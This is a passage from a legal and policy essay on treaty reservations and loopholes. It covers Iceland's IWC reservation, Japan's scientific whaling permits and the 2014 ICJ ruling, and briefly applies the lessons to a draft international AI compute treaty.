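- **Article 23** requires reservations and objections to be in writing and to reach the other parties.

The "object and purpose" test comes from a 1951 opinion of the International Court of Justice on the Genocide Convention. Before then, a state could usually join a treaty with a reservation only if every existing party agreed. The court thought this too strict for a treaty meant to have as many members as possible.

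These rules suit obligations that states exchange in pairs. If one country reserves the right to open foreign diplomats' bags, other countries may open its diplomats' bags, which gives it a reason to hesitate. A whaling ban offers no such remedy, because Sweden gains nothing if it no longer owes Iceland a duty not to whale.

Nineteen states objected to the reservation by June 2003, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *International Convention for the regulation of whaling* gives the wording of nearly all their notes. Italy, Mexico and New Zealand refused to recognise Iceland as a party in relation to themselves, so Iceland had no obligations to them under the treaty. Seven other objectors, including Germany and the United States, accepted that the treaty could apply between them and Iceland. Under Article 21, paragraph 10(e) therefore did not apply between them and Iceland, which was what Iceland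 had asked for.

Sweden tried to avoid this result by declaring that the treaty applied in full "without Iceland benefiting from its reservation". Iceland replied that Sweden's conclusion was "without foundation in international law" and quoted Article 21.

### Was the reservation valid?

No court has ruled on the question. The Whaling Convention does not mention reservations, so the dispute is about the object and purpose test, the missed deadline and the Commission's authority to decide.

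Germany and the Netherlands called the moratorium a fundamental part of the whaling regime, and Germany added that the reservation raised doubts about Iceland's full commitment to the treaty's object and purpose. The treaty's history and text weaken these objections. The treaty operated for decades without a moratorium, and its stated aim includes the orderly development of the whaling industry. Article V also lets any member refuse the moratorium, which makes it hard to call the rule fundamental.

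A better argument against the reservation, made by Portugal, is that Iceland was a member in 1982 and could have objected within ninety days. Chile called the reservation an "untimely" attempt to amend the Schedule. If a state can leave and return with a reservation, the ninety-day deadline in Article V means little, and members can never be sure who will remain bound. Iceland could answer that it had left lawfully and had gone without a vote for ten years as a result, and that nothing in the treaty gives a returning state fewer rights than a new one.

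Both sides changed their position on whether the Commission could decide if Iceland's reservation was acceptable. In July 2001 Norway was among the governments that called the Commission's refusal of Iceland illegal, according to Scoop's *Members Question International IWC's Future* (2001). In March 2003, after the Commission had voted to accept Iceland, Norway told the other parties that this decision bound them all under the principle in Article 20, and that their objections had no legal effect. Some opponents of the reservation had treated the Commission's earlier refusal as final, but objected individually when it reversed itself.

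Norway's later position is probably the sounder one. The Whaling Convention created the Commission, so the Commission is the natural body to accept or refuse a reservation, and in October 2002 it accepted Iceland's. But Iceland itself cast the deciding vote, which weakens the argument.

A ruling against the reservation might not have stopped the hunt. In guidelines completed in 2011, the UN's International Law Commission presumed that a state with an invalid reservation is bound by the whole treaty, unless it has shown that it did not want to join on those terms. In the document it filed to join, Iceland called the reservation an integral part of its consent. If the reservation had been ruled invalid, Iceland would therefore probably have been outside the treaty and free to whale.

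Greenpeace warned in 2002 that other countries could now leave and return on their own terms. Bolivia later did so with the UN's 1961 drug convention, leaving at the start of 2012 and rejoining a year later with a reservation that allows the chewing of coca leaf. Under that convention, such a reservation fails if a third of the parties object. Only fifteen parties objected, out of the roughly sixty needed to block it.

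### The 2026 season and the planned ban

Iceland's one remaining whaling company, Hvalur hf., sent out no boats in 2024 or 2025. For 2026 the government set quotas of 150 fin whales and 168 minke whales, down from 209 and 217 in the licences of December 2024, according to Species Unite's *Iceland's Reduced Whaling Quotas Are Not Enough*. The welfare group Humane World for Animals told Reuters that whalers had killed 80 fin whales by 9 September (AsiaOne, *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated*, 2026). The boats were back in Reykjavík by 20 September after what was probably the last whaling season, according to Sigurðsson's *Líklega síðustu hvalveiðivertíðinni lokið* (2026).

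That prediction rests on a bill due in February 2027. Reuters first reported, in ThePrint's *Iceland to propose whaling ban, leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026), that the bill would include a permanent ban, but three days later wrote only that it could. The government's list of planned bills supports the more cautious version. According to Bjarki Þorsteinsson's summary of the list in Skessuhorn's *Atvinna, ábyrg nýting og hagsmunir nærsamfélagsins*, the government plans a full revision of the whaling law that will consider the case for a permanent ban, and warns of constitutional questions about property and the freedom to pursue an occupation. These questions could matter because Hvalur's current licence runs for five years.

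The minister responsible intends to propose a ban, according to Sæmundsdóttir's *Tollum hótað vegna hvalveiða sem verða bannaðar* (2026). The government has a majority in parliament, but the bill may be hard to pass. When the news site Vísir asked a panel of members of parliament in early September, none said they opposed whaling, as Sæmundsdóttir reported in *Enginn andvígur hvalveiðum* (2026). The council of Hvalfjarðarsveit, the district with the whaling station, protested unanimously against the plan on 29 September, according to Skessuhorn's *Sveitarstjórn mótmælir áformum um bann við hvalveiðum* (2026).

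If the ban passes, Icelandic politics will have ended a hunt that neither treaty law nor the nineteen objections could stop. Hurd describes a compromise plan that would have ended all objections and reservations to the Schedule. After it failed in 2010, he suggested that change might have to come from politics inside the whaling countries. Foreign pressure has probably also helped. Unnamed sources told Sæmundsdóttir that the United States had threatened tariffs over whaling and that EU states had made threats too. The minister cites trade interests as well as animal welfare.

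A ban in Icelandic law would also leave the reservation in place, so a later parliament could repeal the ban and whaling could resume without breaching the treaty. To give up the option more firmly, Iceland would have to withdraw the reservation, which it can do alone at any time. It could then recover the exemption only by leaving the IWC and rejoining again.

### Treaties that forbid reservations

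Drafters can prevent such disputes by prohibiting reservations. The Montreal Protocol permits none. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 permits none to its articles, and allows reservations to its annexes only if they are compatible with its object and purpose. Almost every country has joined both treaties despite these clauses, probably in part because both limit trade with non-members.

States that want special treatment under such a treaty have to bargain for it openly. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first because they didn't want to pay to replace CFCs. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after the parties agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries with the cost. The treaty already gave those countries ten extra years to comply. Both the fund and the extra time were open to every developing country that qualified, and the extra time had an end date.

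Governments can also obtain exemptions through domestic law. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it insisted that it kept the right to attach reservations despite the treaty's clause against them. It also required that chemical samples taken by inspectors stay in the United States. A 1998 law then let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. These measures had much the same effect as a reservation, and other parties had no formal procedure for refusing them.

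The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, allows only one reservation, which lets federal states adapt their obligations to the division of powers between central and regional governments. But each party also declares whether it will apply the convention's principles to private companies directly or take other measures. A government that wants lighter obligations for its AI industry therefore has little need for a reservation.

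### What a late joiner could demand

The fifteen articles of the MIRI draft appear to contain no clause on reservations, so the Vienna rules would apply by default. Because the draft creates its own governing bodies, the decision on whether to accept a reservation would probably fall to the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. These vetoes are a stronger barrier than the IWC's simple majority, but the two powers could trade favours. The United States might accept a reservation from a country that hosts American data centres if China got one for a partner of its own.

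The Council would have good reason to let a reluctant state in. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They propose attracting other states with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and falling back on economic sanctions where necessary. These incentives work best on countries that still need chips, so a country that already has them could negotiate from a much better position.

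Suppose a state stays out for three years and builds a data centre with the capacity of 100,000 H100s. It then offers to join and open the site to inspectors, on three conditions:

- its national AI developer may train models with up to 10^25 FLOP, ten times the Strict Threshold;
- inspectors may not enter the part of the site that serves its armed forces;
- it may resume larger runs if the Council has not set out terms for ending the pause "within reasonable time".

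At half their rated speed, the chips would complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a little over two days, so the first condition would allow more than 150 such runs a year. The second would make even that limit hard to verify. The third copies Iceland's wording and would let the state judge for itself when a reasonable time had passed.

The first condition ought to fail the object and purpose test, since the draft exists to prevent training on that scale. But the Council would apply the test while trying to recruit the state, and if it refused the reservation, inspectors would be unable to visit a large data centre. Once the Council had accepted one reservation, existing members could give twelve months' notice, leave and ask to rejoin on the same terms.

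A state with that much leverage might prefer a seat on the Council to any reservation. Scher and colleagues expect the Council could expand to include states with "specific leverage over AI development". If a new member had the same veto as the first two, it could block every later cut in the training limit for everyone.

The draft could close most of this loophole by banning reservations to its articles and numerical limits. The treaty text would then set out any transitional terms, with an end date, as the Montreal Protocol does, and they would be open to every state in the same position. For instance, a new party might get twelve months to bring its existing chips under monitoring, with no training above the Strict Threshold in the meantime. A state that leaves and returns should have to accept every limit in force on the day it rejoins, and place any model it trained while outside under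 the treaty's restrictions.

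## Scientific whaling under permits that states gave themselves

When Iceland rejoined the IWC in 2002, it promised not to authorise commercial whaling before 2006. Icelandic whalers killed 37 minke whales in 2003. The hunt didn't break the promise, because the government had licensed it as scientific research under Article VIII of the Whaling Convention.

Only Japan, Iceland, Norway and South Korea have used these licences, called special permits, since the moratorium began, according to *The International Whaling Convention (IWC) and Legal Issues Related to Aboriginal Rights* (Alexander, 2013). Japanese whalers killed about 15,000 whales under permit between 1987 and early 2014, roughly 94 per cent of the four countries' total.

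### What Article VIII allows

The first paragraph of the article lets any member government give its own nationals a permit to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Killing whales under such a permit is "exempt from the operation of this Convention", so catch limits, closed seasons and sanctuaries don't apply. The government sets the number of whales and any other conditions as it "thinks fit". It must report each permit to the Commission at once but doesn't need anyone's approval.

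The second paragraph requires whalers to process the carcasses "so far as practicable", and the government decides what happens to the proceeds. New Zealand (2013) pointed out to the International Court of Justice, in a case about Japan's permits, that this allows a government to sell the meat but doesn't oblige it to.

Under the third paragraph, governments must pass on their research results at least once a year. Under the fourth, they are supposed to collect biological data from ordinary commercial whaling as well. New Zealand concluded from this that if every whaler is supposed to collect data, collecting data can't by itself turn a hunt into research.

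Governments had already written a similar clause into their 1937 whaling agreement, and the 1946 clause was uncontroversial. The IWC's 2003 *Resolution on Whaling under Special Permit* observed that biologists at the time had few ways to study whales without killing them.

A later rule gives the Scientific Committee a look at each permit in advance. Paragraph 30 of the Schedule, which the Commission adopted in 1979, requires a government to submit its proposal before issuing the permit. In the text reproduced by the Marine Mammal Commission, a US agency, the proposal should state:

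- the objectives of the research;
- the number, sex, size and stock of the whales;
- the opportunities for foreign scientists to take part;
- the possible effect on the stock.

The Committee then reviews the proposal and comments on it, but it can't refuse a permit or reduce the catch. When its members disagree, it generally doesn't adopt the majority's view, according to the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The Commission can then pass a resolution, but this is only a recommendation.

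### Permits before the moratorium

Governments mostly used the clause modestly at first. New Zealand calculated that permits issued before 1985 led to an average catch of 33 whales each. Most permits were for fewer than 25, and many for fewer than 10.

Members also criticised each other's permits, sometimes successfully. In 1956 Norway objected that a British permit to test an electric harpoon had nothing to do with scientific research. Britain suspended the permit and killed no whales under it. In 1963, after some larger catches, the Commission endorsed a proposal that each permit should cover the lowest number of whales necessary. A year later the Scientific Committee was worried about "rather large" samples, which ranged from two whales to 120.

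In the late 1970s Japan used the clause to issue the biggest early permit, for 240 Bryde's whales from a stock whose commercial catch limit the Commission had set at zero. The Commission responded by making advance review of permits compulsory, but it still let governments decide how many whales to take. Members therefore already knew about this weakness when they voted for the moratorium a few years later.

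### The programmes after 1985

South Korea killed 69 minke whales under permit in 1986, for a study of the stock in its own waters, and stopped after one season. Norway killed 51 minke whales between 1988 and 1990, after suspending its commercial hunt, and another 238 between 1992 and 1994.

Iceland and Japan ran larger programmes. Japan's were called JARPA and JARPA II in the Antarctic, and JARPN and JARPN II in the western North Pacific. The catch totals below come from the IWC's *List of catches since the moratorium came into place*, which includes whales that were shot and lost.

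| Programme | Planned catch per year | Whales killed | Main stated aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland, 1986–89 | 80 fin, 80 minke, 40 sei | 292 fin, 70 sei | Biology and size of the stocks |
| Iceland, 2003–07 | 100 minke, 100 fin, 50 sei | 200 minke | Diet and effect on fish stocks |
| JARPA, 1987/88–2004/05 | 300 minke, later 400 | 6,816 minke | Death rate and stock size; later also ecosystem and stock structure |
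| JARPN, 1994–99 | 100 minke | 498 minke, 1 Bryde's | Stock structure; later also diet |
| JARPN II, 2000–13 | 220 minke, 100 sei, 50 Bryde's, 10 sperm at full scale | 2,090 minke, 1,089 sei, 657 Bryde's, 56 sperm | Diet and competition with fisheries |
| JARPA II, 2005/06–2013/14 | 850 minke, 50 fin, 50 humpback | 3,894 minke, 18 fin | Ecosystem monitoring and competition between whale species |

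The table ends with the last season before the International Court of Justice ruled against JARPA II in March 2014. JARPN II continued on a smaller scale until 2016.

Japan started JARPA in the first season the moratorium applied to it. It originally planned to kill 825 minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year. It then dropped the sperm whales and cut the minke target to 300, explaining that a longer programme could get accurate results from smaller yearly samples. It raised the target to 400 in 1995. Both targets allowed a margin of 10 per cent either way.

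In 2005 Japan launched JARPA II, with a target of 850 minke whales a year, about twice as many as before. It also planned to take 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year after a two-year trial. The programme's objectives were to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model competition between whale species, track changes in stock structure, and improve the management of minke whales.

The competition model drew partly on the "krill surplus hypothesis". It holds that whalers killed so many of the largest whales that more krill was left for the smaller minke whales, which then multiplied. As fin and humpback whales recovered, minke numbers might fall again. Japan said it was including the hypothesis only as one of several possible explanations and wasn't trying to prove it.

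Catches soon fell well short of the plan. Whalers killed 856 minke whales in the first season but only 103 in 2012/13. Over nine seasons they took about half the planned number. They killed no humpbacks, because Japan had agreed to a request from the IWC's chair, and very few fin whales, partly because the factory ship couldn't haul large whales aboard. Japan nevertheless kept the same objectives and targets.

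In the North Pacific, whalers came much closer to their target for sei whales, taking between 96 and 101 every year from 2004 to 2013. In the same period, they took only 1 to 6 sperm whales a year, against a target of 10. Sei whale meat sells well in Japan and sperm whale meat doesn't, so the market may have partly guided the hunt. But sperm whales are large and harder to handle, which could also explain the difference.

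Japan caught an average of about 560 whales a year under permit from 1987 to early 2014. The earlier average of 33 is per permit, not per year, so the two can't be compared directly. Still, Japan killed 1,243 whales in its 2005 Pacific and 2005/06 Antarctic seasons, about five times the largest catch under any permit before the moratorium.

Whaling under permits replaced only part of Japan's commercial catch. In its last commercial seasons under its objection to the moratorium, Japan killed 1,941 minke whales in the Antarctic and 809 whales of various species off its own coast. In the first season of JARPA, its Antarctic research programme, it killed 273 whales, about a tenth of that combined total. By 2005 its annual catch under permits had risen to 45 per cent of the total.

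### Where the money came from

Japan issued its Antarctic permits to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a non-profit foundation established in 1987, the year JARPA began. The government subsidised and supervised the institute, which chartered its ships and crews from Kyodo Senpaku, a company formed the same year from the remains of the commercial fleet. Kyodo Senpaku also sold the meat, and the proceeds helped pay for the next expedition.

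In the mid-2000s consumers paid for most of the research by buying the whale meat, which brought in roughly 5 to 7 billion yen a year (about $45 million to $65 million). The International Fund for Animal Welfare, which campaigns against whaling, put the average public subsidy at 782 million yen a year (nearly $10 million) in *The Economics of Japanese Whaling* (2013).

Sales then collapsed, to about 2 billion yen in 2011. At auctions between November 2011 and March 2012, the institute offered around 1,200 tonnes of meat from the North Pacific and failed to sell three-quarters of it. The government provided an extra 2.28 billion yen from the budget for rebuilding after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, and officials argued that some of the damaged coastal towns depended on whaling. That year the state probably contributed more than meat sales brought in.

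Australia, which had brought the case against Japan, argued that Antarctic catches had fallen because the fleet adjusted its seasons to a shrinking market. Japan blamed a fire on its factory ship in 2007 and sabotage by the protest group Sea Shepherd. Sabotage probably reduced some catches. But the International Court of Justice noted that minke catches had already dropped to 505 and 551 in the two seasons before the incidents Japan cited.

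Norway's whalers also faced weak demand, and they left most of their quota unused. In Japan, public subsidies kept the fleet sailing when customers lost interest. They preserved an industry as well as a research programme, and some officials described this as a purpose of the hunt. In 1983 one said the government's goal was "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". In 2012 the head of the Fisheries Agency told a parliamentary committee that the Antarctic programme was necessary for a stable supply of minke meat, which he said was prized as sashimi.

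Japan replied that Australia had taken the statements from the 1980s out of context. The Commission had cited a lack of data to justify the moratorium, so Japan argued that it made sense to start collecting data at once. Japan also argued that a government may do research in order to resume sustainable commercial whaling. This argument has some merit, since paragraph 10(e) provided for a scientific review of the ban, but research for that purpose doesn't require a permanent supply of meat.

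When Japan resumed commercial whaling in 2019, the day after it left the IWC, it used the factory ship that had served its research programmes and small coastal boats that had caught minke whales for JARPN II since 2002. Without the permits, Japan would have had to rebuild a fleet, find experienced crews and win back customers after more than thirty years.

Norway and Iceland also hunted whales under research permits before they resumed commercial whaling, though for shorter periods. Norway's last research hunt, from 1992 to 1994, overlapped for two seasons with its renewed commercial hunt. Iceland killed 101 minke whales under permit between 2003 and 2005, then resumed commercial whaling in 2006 while the research catch was still under way.

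Iceland's first programme had depended on exports, mainly to Japan. Iceland killed an average of 90 whales a year under it between 1986 and 1989, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a report by several campaign groups. In 1986 the Commission recommended that meat from research whales be used mainly for local consumption. Under American pressure, Iceland promised to use 51 per cent of the meat at home, which left almost half for sale abroad.

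### Did the research need dead whales?

Japan's case for killing whales rested on evidence about their age, diet and reproduction. Researchers can determine a baleen whale's age by counting the layers in the waxy plug in its ear canal, much like tree rings. They examined whales' stomachs to see what and how much they had eaten, and their ovaries and other organs to find out when they matured and how often they became pregnant.

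Both sides accepted that researchers have to kill a whale to examine its stomach contents or internal organs. Without killing whales, they can take small skin samples with a dart, fit satellite tags and count whales from ships. Japan used some of these methods on larger species, but said they were impractical for minke whales and would take too much time and money. Its case for killing whales was weaker on stock structure, because skin samples can supply the DNA needed to tell one stock from another. For that work, the JARPA II plan mostly used tissue from whales that would be killed for the programme's other objectives.

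Australia's experts doubted that the data were worth collecting. They questioned the reliability of ages read from ear plugs and pointed out that biologists already knew what Antarctic minke whales eat. They also said that darts, tags and other techniques had improved greatly since the 1980s.

Much of the argument concerned the RMP, the IWC's unused formula for catch limits. Australia argued that the formula needs only whale counts and past catches, so most of the data JARPA collected was of no use for it. Japan answered that applying the formula still required a huge amount of data, such as where one stock ends and another begins. Japan also thought that better knowledge of how species interact might show that the RMP's limits were too low.

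JARPA's attempt to estimate natural mortality, the share of whales that die of natural causes each year, shows why a large sample may not settle a question. Suppose that in a random sample each age group is 5 per cent smaller than the group one year younger. If births have been steady, about 5 per cent of whales die each year. But if births have been rising by 2 per cent a year, the older groups are smaller partly because fewer whales were born in earlier years, and the death rate is only about 3 per cent.

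The number of whales of age *a* is proportional to e^(−(M+r)a), where *M* is the death rate and *r* is the population's growth rate. Researchers can estimate only the sum of *M* and *r* from the ages. Killing more whales makes that estimate more precise but doesn't separate *M* from *r*. To separate them, researchers need an independent estimate of population growth, and the counts of Antarctic minke whales were too uncertain to give a good one.

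### What the reviewers concluded

The Scientific Committee reviewed JARPA twice. At the halfway point in 1997, it found that the results were not required for management under the RMP but could improve it. For example, they might allow a larger catch of minke whales without a greater risk of depleting them. This would benefit a government that wanted to resume whaling, but opponents had no reason to value it.

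The Commission, where governments vote, was more critical of JARPA and JARPN than its scientists were. In 1997 it affirmed that the two programs did not address critically important research needs, according to the IWC's *Resolution 1998-4* (1998).

At the final review in December 2006, the reviewers agreed that JARPA had reached none of its original goals. Japan had killed more than 6,700 whales over 18 years, but the program's estimate of natural mortality was so imprecise that the rate was still effectively unknown. The reviewers also considered the data valuable for studying the role of whales in the ecosystem. Japan later argued that further work had answered the main criticism, since in 2010 the Committee accepted a mortality estimate based on JARPA data.

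Japan submitted its plan for JARPA II in March 2005 and began the hunt that November, a year before the final review of JARPA. Japan said that waiting for the review would have left a gap of one or two years in the data. Sixty-three members of the Scientific Committee refused to assess the JARPA II plan until they had seen JARPA's results.

By the time of the court hearings in 2013, JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme. Together they used data from nine whales, and neither addressed the programme's stated objectives. Japan had also sent the Scientific Committee eight papers, six of which were reports on the voyages.

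Two papers is very little output for the programme's first six-year phase, which ended in 2011, even allowing for Japan's schedule. The plan called for six years of minke data before analysis and twelve for the other species, so the main results were bound to come late. Lars Walløe, the Norwegian scientist Japan called as its expert, testified that the programme had already produced valuable information and that hostility to lethal methods made it hard to work with foreign researchers.

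Iceland's second programme did better with a much smaller catch. Its scientists examined 200 minke whales and reported that the whales were eating less krill and capelin than before and more of other fish, including cod and haddock. Iceland stopped killing whales for research once it had this sample. By then, however, it could whale commercially under its reservation, so it no longer needed research permits to keep its boats working.

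Japan was right that it had to kill whales to answer some of its research questions. But it never showed that it had to kill so many, or that the answers mattered enough to whale management to justify the catch.

### Why the clause let so much through

Article VIII let a government that wanted to kill whales decide for itself whether the killing was research. Japan argued that the state issuing a permit was in the best position to judge. Australia and New Zealand thought the test had to be objective, but no court backed that view until Japan had whaled in the Antarctic under permit for 27 seasons.

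The lack of a cap did at least as much damage. If the Commission had been able to limit each programme to 33 whales a year, the earlier average per permit, Japan's two programmes could have taken 66 a year instead of about 560. A government could still have called a doubtful project science, but 66 whales wouldn't have supported a factory ship and its crew. Regulators can also enforce a cap without judging the quality of the research.

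Reviews of the permits made little difference because governments had no duty to act on them. By New Zealand's count, the Commission passed 40 resolutions on special permits in the thirty years to 2013. Japan accepted that it had to give them due regard but not that it had to follow them. In 2007 members voted 40 to 2, with one abstention, to criticise JARPA, and the fleet killed 551 minke whales the following season. Critical reviews had more effect on governments with less at stake. For instance, Russia gave up a planned research hunt in the early 1990s after the Committee and the Commission raised concerns.

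Selling the meat gave Japan a financial reason to prefer killing whales to methods such as satellite tagging, which cost money and brought none in. A paper that Japan submitted to the Scientific Committee in 2007 called lethal methods "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of the research. The treaty could have kept the rule against waste and removed this incentive by sending the proceeds to a common research fund controlled by the Commission. Japan would then have had to pay for each expedition itself, and a smaller sample would have saved it money.

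## The 2014 court ruling on what counts as scientific research

On 31 March 2014 the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states, ruled that Japan's permits for JARPA II, its second Antarctic research programme, were not "for purposes of scientific research". The whales killed under those permits therefore counted against a catch limit of zero. The court was the first international court to interpret Article VIII.

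### How the case reached the court

The Whaling Convention has no clause that sends disputes to a court, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both governments have consented. Australia had consented in 2002 and Japan in 2007, by accepting the court's jurisdiction in disputes with any state that did the same. Australia filed its case against Japan on 31 May 2010. New Zealand intervened in 2012 to argue how the treaty should be interpreted, but did not become a party.

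Japan tried to stop the case by invoking an exception in Australia's declaration. These declarations are reciprocal, so each side can rely on the other's exceptions. This one covered disputes over maritime boundaries, including disputes over the exploitation of areas where the boundary was not yet settled. Some of the whaling took place in waters off Antarctica that Australia claims, though Japan doesn't recognise the claim. The judges unanimously rejected Japan's objection because a boundary dispute requires overlapping claims, and Japan claimed no rights in those waters.

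Australia then argued that JARPA II was "merely a guise" for commercial whaling. It proposed four criteria for genuine research under Article VIII: achievable aims that matter for managing whale stocks, suitable methods (with killing only as a last resort), peer review, and no harm to the stocks. Japan answered that judges could step in only if a government's decision to issue a permit was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or made in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings in July 2013, it changed its position and accepted that the decision had to be "objectively reasonable". This concession probably hurt Japan's case, because the judges could now ask Japan for its reasons without first doubting its honesty.

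### The test

The International Court of Justice held that a government may refuse a permit or set its conditions, but whether the killing is for scientific research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". The judges divided the treaty's phrase into two requirements. The programme must involve scientific research, and the killing must be "for purposes of" that research. A hunt that produced real data could still fail the second requirement if it killed more whales than the research called for.

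The court declined to define science. It said Australia's four criteria reflected what one expert considered well-conceived research and were not an interpretation of the treaty. It also found that the IWC's resolutions did not oblige Japan to kill whales only as a last resort, because Japan had not supported many of them. JARPA II had stated aims, and its scientists collected and analysed data systematically, so the judges accepted that it was, broadly, research. Nick Gales, one of Australia's expert witnesses, explains in the Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling* that the judges concentrated on JARPA II's purpose.

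To decide what the killing was for, the judges asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to Japan's stated objectives. They did not ask whether those objectives were worthwhile or whether Japan had chosen the best way to reach them. Officials' motives did not settle the matter either, because a government may also want to keep whalers in work, provided that the research aims alone justify the whole programme.

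The same reasoning applies to sales of meat. Suppose a study reasonably needs 100 whales, but the expedition would have to sell the meat of 300 to cover its costs. The government may sell the meat of the 100, but it has to find the rest of the money elsewhere.

The court named seven factors that may bear on whether a programme is reasonable: the decision to use lethal methods, the scale of the killing, how researchers chose sample sizes, the gap between targets and catches, the time frame, the scientific output, and coordination with related research. It also expected the government that issued the permit to explain the basis for its decision, and JARPA II failed largely because Japan couldn't.

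### Lethal methods and the scale of the hunt

The court did not object to killing whales as such, because researchers could get some of the data only that way. It did check whether Japan had considered killing fewer, partly because the IWC's members had recommended by consensus that governments look into non-lethal methods.

During the hearings, a judge asked what analysis of non-lethal methods Japan had done before setting its targets. Japan pointed to two documents. One was a single page from 1997 that summarised a disagreement in the Scientific Committee. The other was an unpublished paper about the earlier programme, JARPA, written in 2007, two years after JARPA II began. The JARPA II plan covered the need to kill whales in two short paragraphs. The court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether a smaller catch and more non-lethal work could achieve the same aims.

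Japan had to justify the scale of JARPA II, which had a yearly target for minke whales about twice JARPA's and added fin whales and humpbacks. It said JARPA II was more ambitious because it would model a whole ecosystem and the competition between species. But Japan also described the two programmes' methods as "basically the same", and it had started JARPA II before the final review of JARPA to avoid a gap in the data. The judges reasoned that if continuity was so important, Japan could have kept to the old maximum of 440 minke whales during the two trial years. Instead, its whalers killed more than 850 in the first year. The judges thought this supported Australia's theory that Japan's priority was to keep whaling without a break.

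### How Japan arrived at 850 whales

The number of whales a study needs depends on how small a change it is meant to detect, how many years it has and how accurate the answer must be. Japan's plan included sample-size calculations for the share of mature female minke whales that are pregnant. The figures below, from the International Court of Justice's judgment, are the numbers of whales needed each year to detect a decline in that share from a starting level of 90 per cent.

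| Length of study | Decline of 1% a year | Decline of 1.5% a year | Decline of 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 1,617 whales | 663 whales | 348 whales |
| 12 years | 213 whales | 87 whales | 45 whales |

The yearly sample is roughly proportional to 1/(*b*²*T*³), where *b* is the yearly change and *T* is the length of the study. A study that runs twice as long therefore needs about an eighth as many whales each year. To detect a decline of 1.5 per cent, whalers would kill 3,978 whales in total over six years but 1,044 over twelve.

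Japan's researchers chose a six-year study period and a decline of 1 to 1.5 per cent, which gave a range of 663 to 1,617 whales a year. A shorter study gives earlier warning of trouble in a stock, and the court did not call six years unreasonable. But Japan first suggested that the period matched JARPA II's own six-yearly review, then withdrew that explanation and tied the period to reviews of the RMP, the IWC's formula for catch limits. Japan's own expert, Lars Walløe, called the choice "arbitrary".

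The calculations for other research questions had the same weakness. Six items determined the minke target, and the plan explained the choices behind only one of them, the age at which whales mature. Yet the choices consistently led to a total of around 850. Australia argued that Japan had started from that number and worked backwards, and the court thought the lack of explanation supported this. Walløe thought 850 was about right, based on calculations he didn't show the court. He also had the impression that the need for funding had influenced the sample sizes, though he saw nothing wrong with that.

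The samples of fin whales and humpbacks, by contrast, were too small. Japan's researchers had calculated that they needed at least 131 of each species a year to detect a given change in the age of maturity, even in a twelve-year study. They settled on 50 without explaining what they had given up. Walløe added that a random sample of fin whales was impossible, since most of them live north of the research area and the ship could take only the smaller ones.

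These flaws also undermined the target for minke whales. Japan had justified raising it to 850 by saying it needed to study how the three species compete, which it could hardly do with poor data on two of them.

### Catches, time frame and results

Catches averaged only about 450 minke whales a year, but Japan told the court they could still yield useful results if it ran the research for longer or accepted less accuracy. That defence damaged its case because it implied the programme had never needed to catch 850. Japan also said it could improve its ecosystem models with non-lethal data on fin whales and humpbacks, in which case it had no strict need to kill them. Its yearly permits still authorised killing humpbacks, although it had suspended that hunt in 2007.

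JARPA II had no end date. Japan said that monitoring an ecosystem is continuous work, but the International Court of Justice thought a "time frame with intermediary targets" would have been more appropriate, as the IWC's guidelines suggest. Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed articles, three conference presentations and its papers for the Scientific Committee, and the judges called this output limited.

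Japan's evidence of cooperation with other Japanese institutes came from JARPA rather than JARPA II. Walløe accepted that the programme could work more closely with Japan's National Institute of Polar Research. Foreign scientists' views on whaling would not have prevented this.

The court did not rank the factors, but it devoted 68 paragraphs to sample sizes and catches and only ten to time frame, output and cooperation together. A programme that explains its sample sizes and catches well might therefore count as scientific research even if it has published little.

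### The votes and the dissents

The judges found by twelve votes to four that the permits fell outside Article VIII and that Japan had broken the moratorium in every year it issued them. They found by the same margin that Japan had also broken the ban on factory-ship whaling and the Southern Ocean Sanctuary rule by killing fin whales. Killing minke whales broke neither rule, because the factory-ship ban excludes them and Japan had lodged an objection to the sanctuary for that species.

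The court found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met its duty to submit research plans to the Scientific Committee in advance. A government could therefore follow the whole review procedure and still be whaling illegally.

Judges Owada, Abraham, Bennouna and Yusuf voted against the main findings. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 31 March 2014* (2014) sets out the arguments of the first three. Hisashi Owada, the court's Japanese member, thought the treaty left the design of research mainly to the government that issued the permit, and that the court should have presumed good faith and made Australia prove that the programme was unreasonable. He traced the standard of objective reasonableness to a World Trade Organization case in which the appeal body had warned panels not to replace a government's scientific judgment with their own, and he believed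 the majority had done this.

Abraham argued that nobody can decide what a programme is "for" without asking what the government is trying to do. He thought that a ruling against Japan implied bad faith, and that the majority had raised only doubts. Bennouna objected that the moratorium covers commercial whaling, and that the court had never shown JARPA II to be commercial. He thought it was not, because Japan did not run it for profit.

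Owada's concern about the burden of proof is reasonable, because a court that counts missing explanations against a government will condemn a careless programme as readily as a dishonest one. But only Japan knew how it had chosen its sample sizes, and some of the most damaging evidence came from its own plan and expert. Judge Keith, who voted with the majority, asked only whether coherent scientific reasoning could support the decision, and found that Japan had not met even this standard.

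Under Bennouna's reading, a loss-making hunt with no valid research purpose would have escaped the moratorium. The majority held that the zero limit covers all whaling except valid research and aboriginal subsistence hunting, so it didn't have to decide whether JARPA II was a business.

### A late victory

The court ordered Japan to revoke its JARPA II permits and issue no more for that programme. Japan said it would abide by the ruling, and it cancelled its 2014/15 Antarctic hunt, according to The Maritime Executive's *Japan Proposes New Antarctic Whaling Plan* (2014). The order did not cover Japan's research hunt in the North Pacific, which continued. Australia had also asked the court to ban any future permit that was not for scientific research, but the judges thought this unnecessary because every IWC member is already obliged not to issue such permits.

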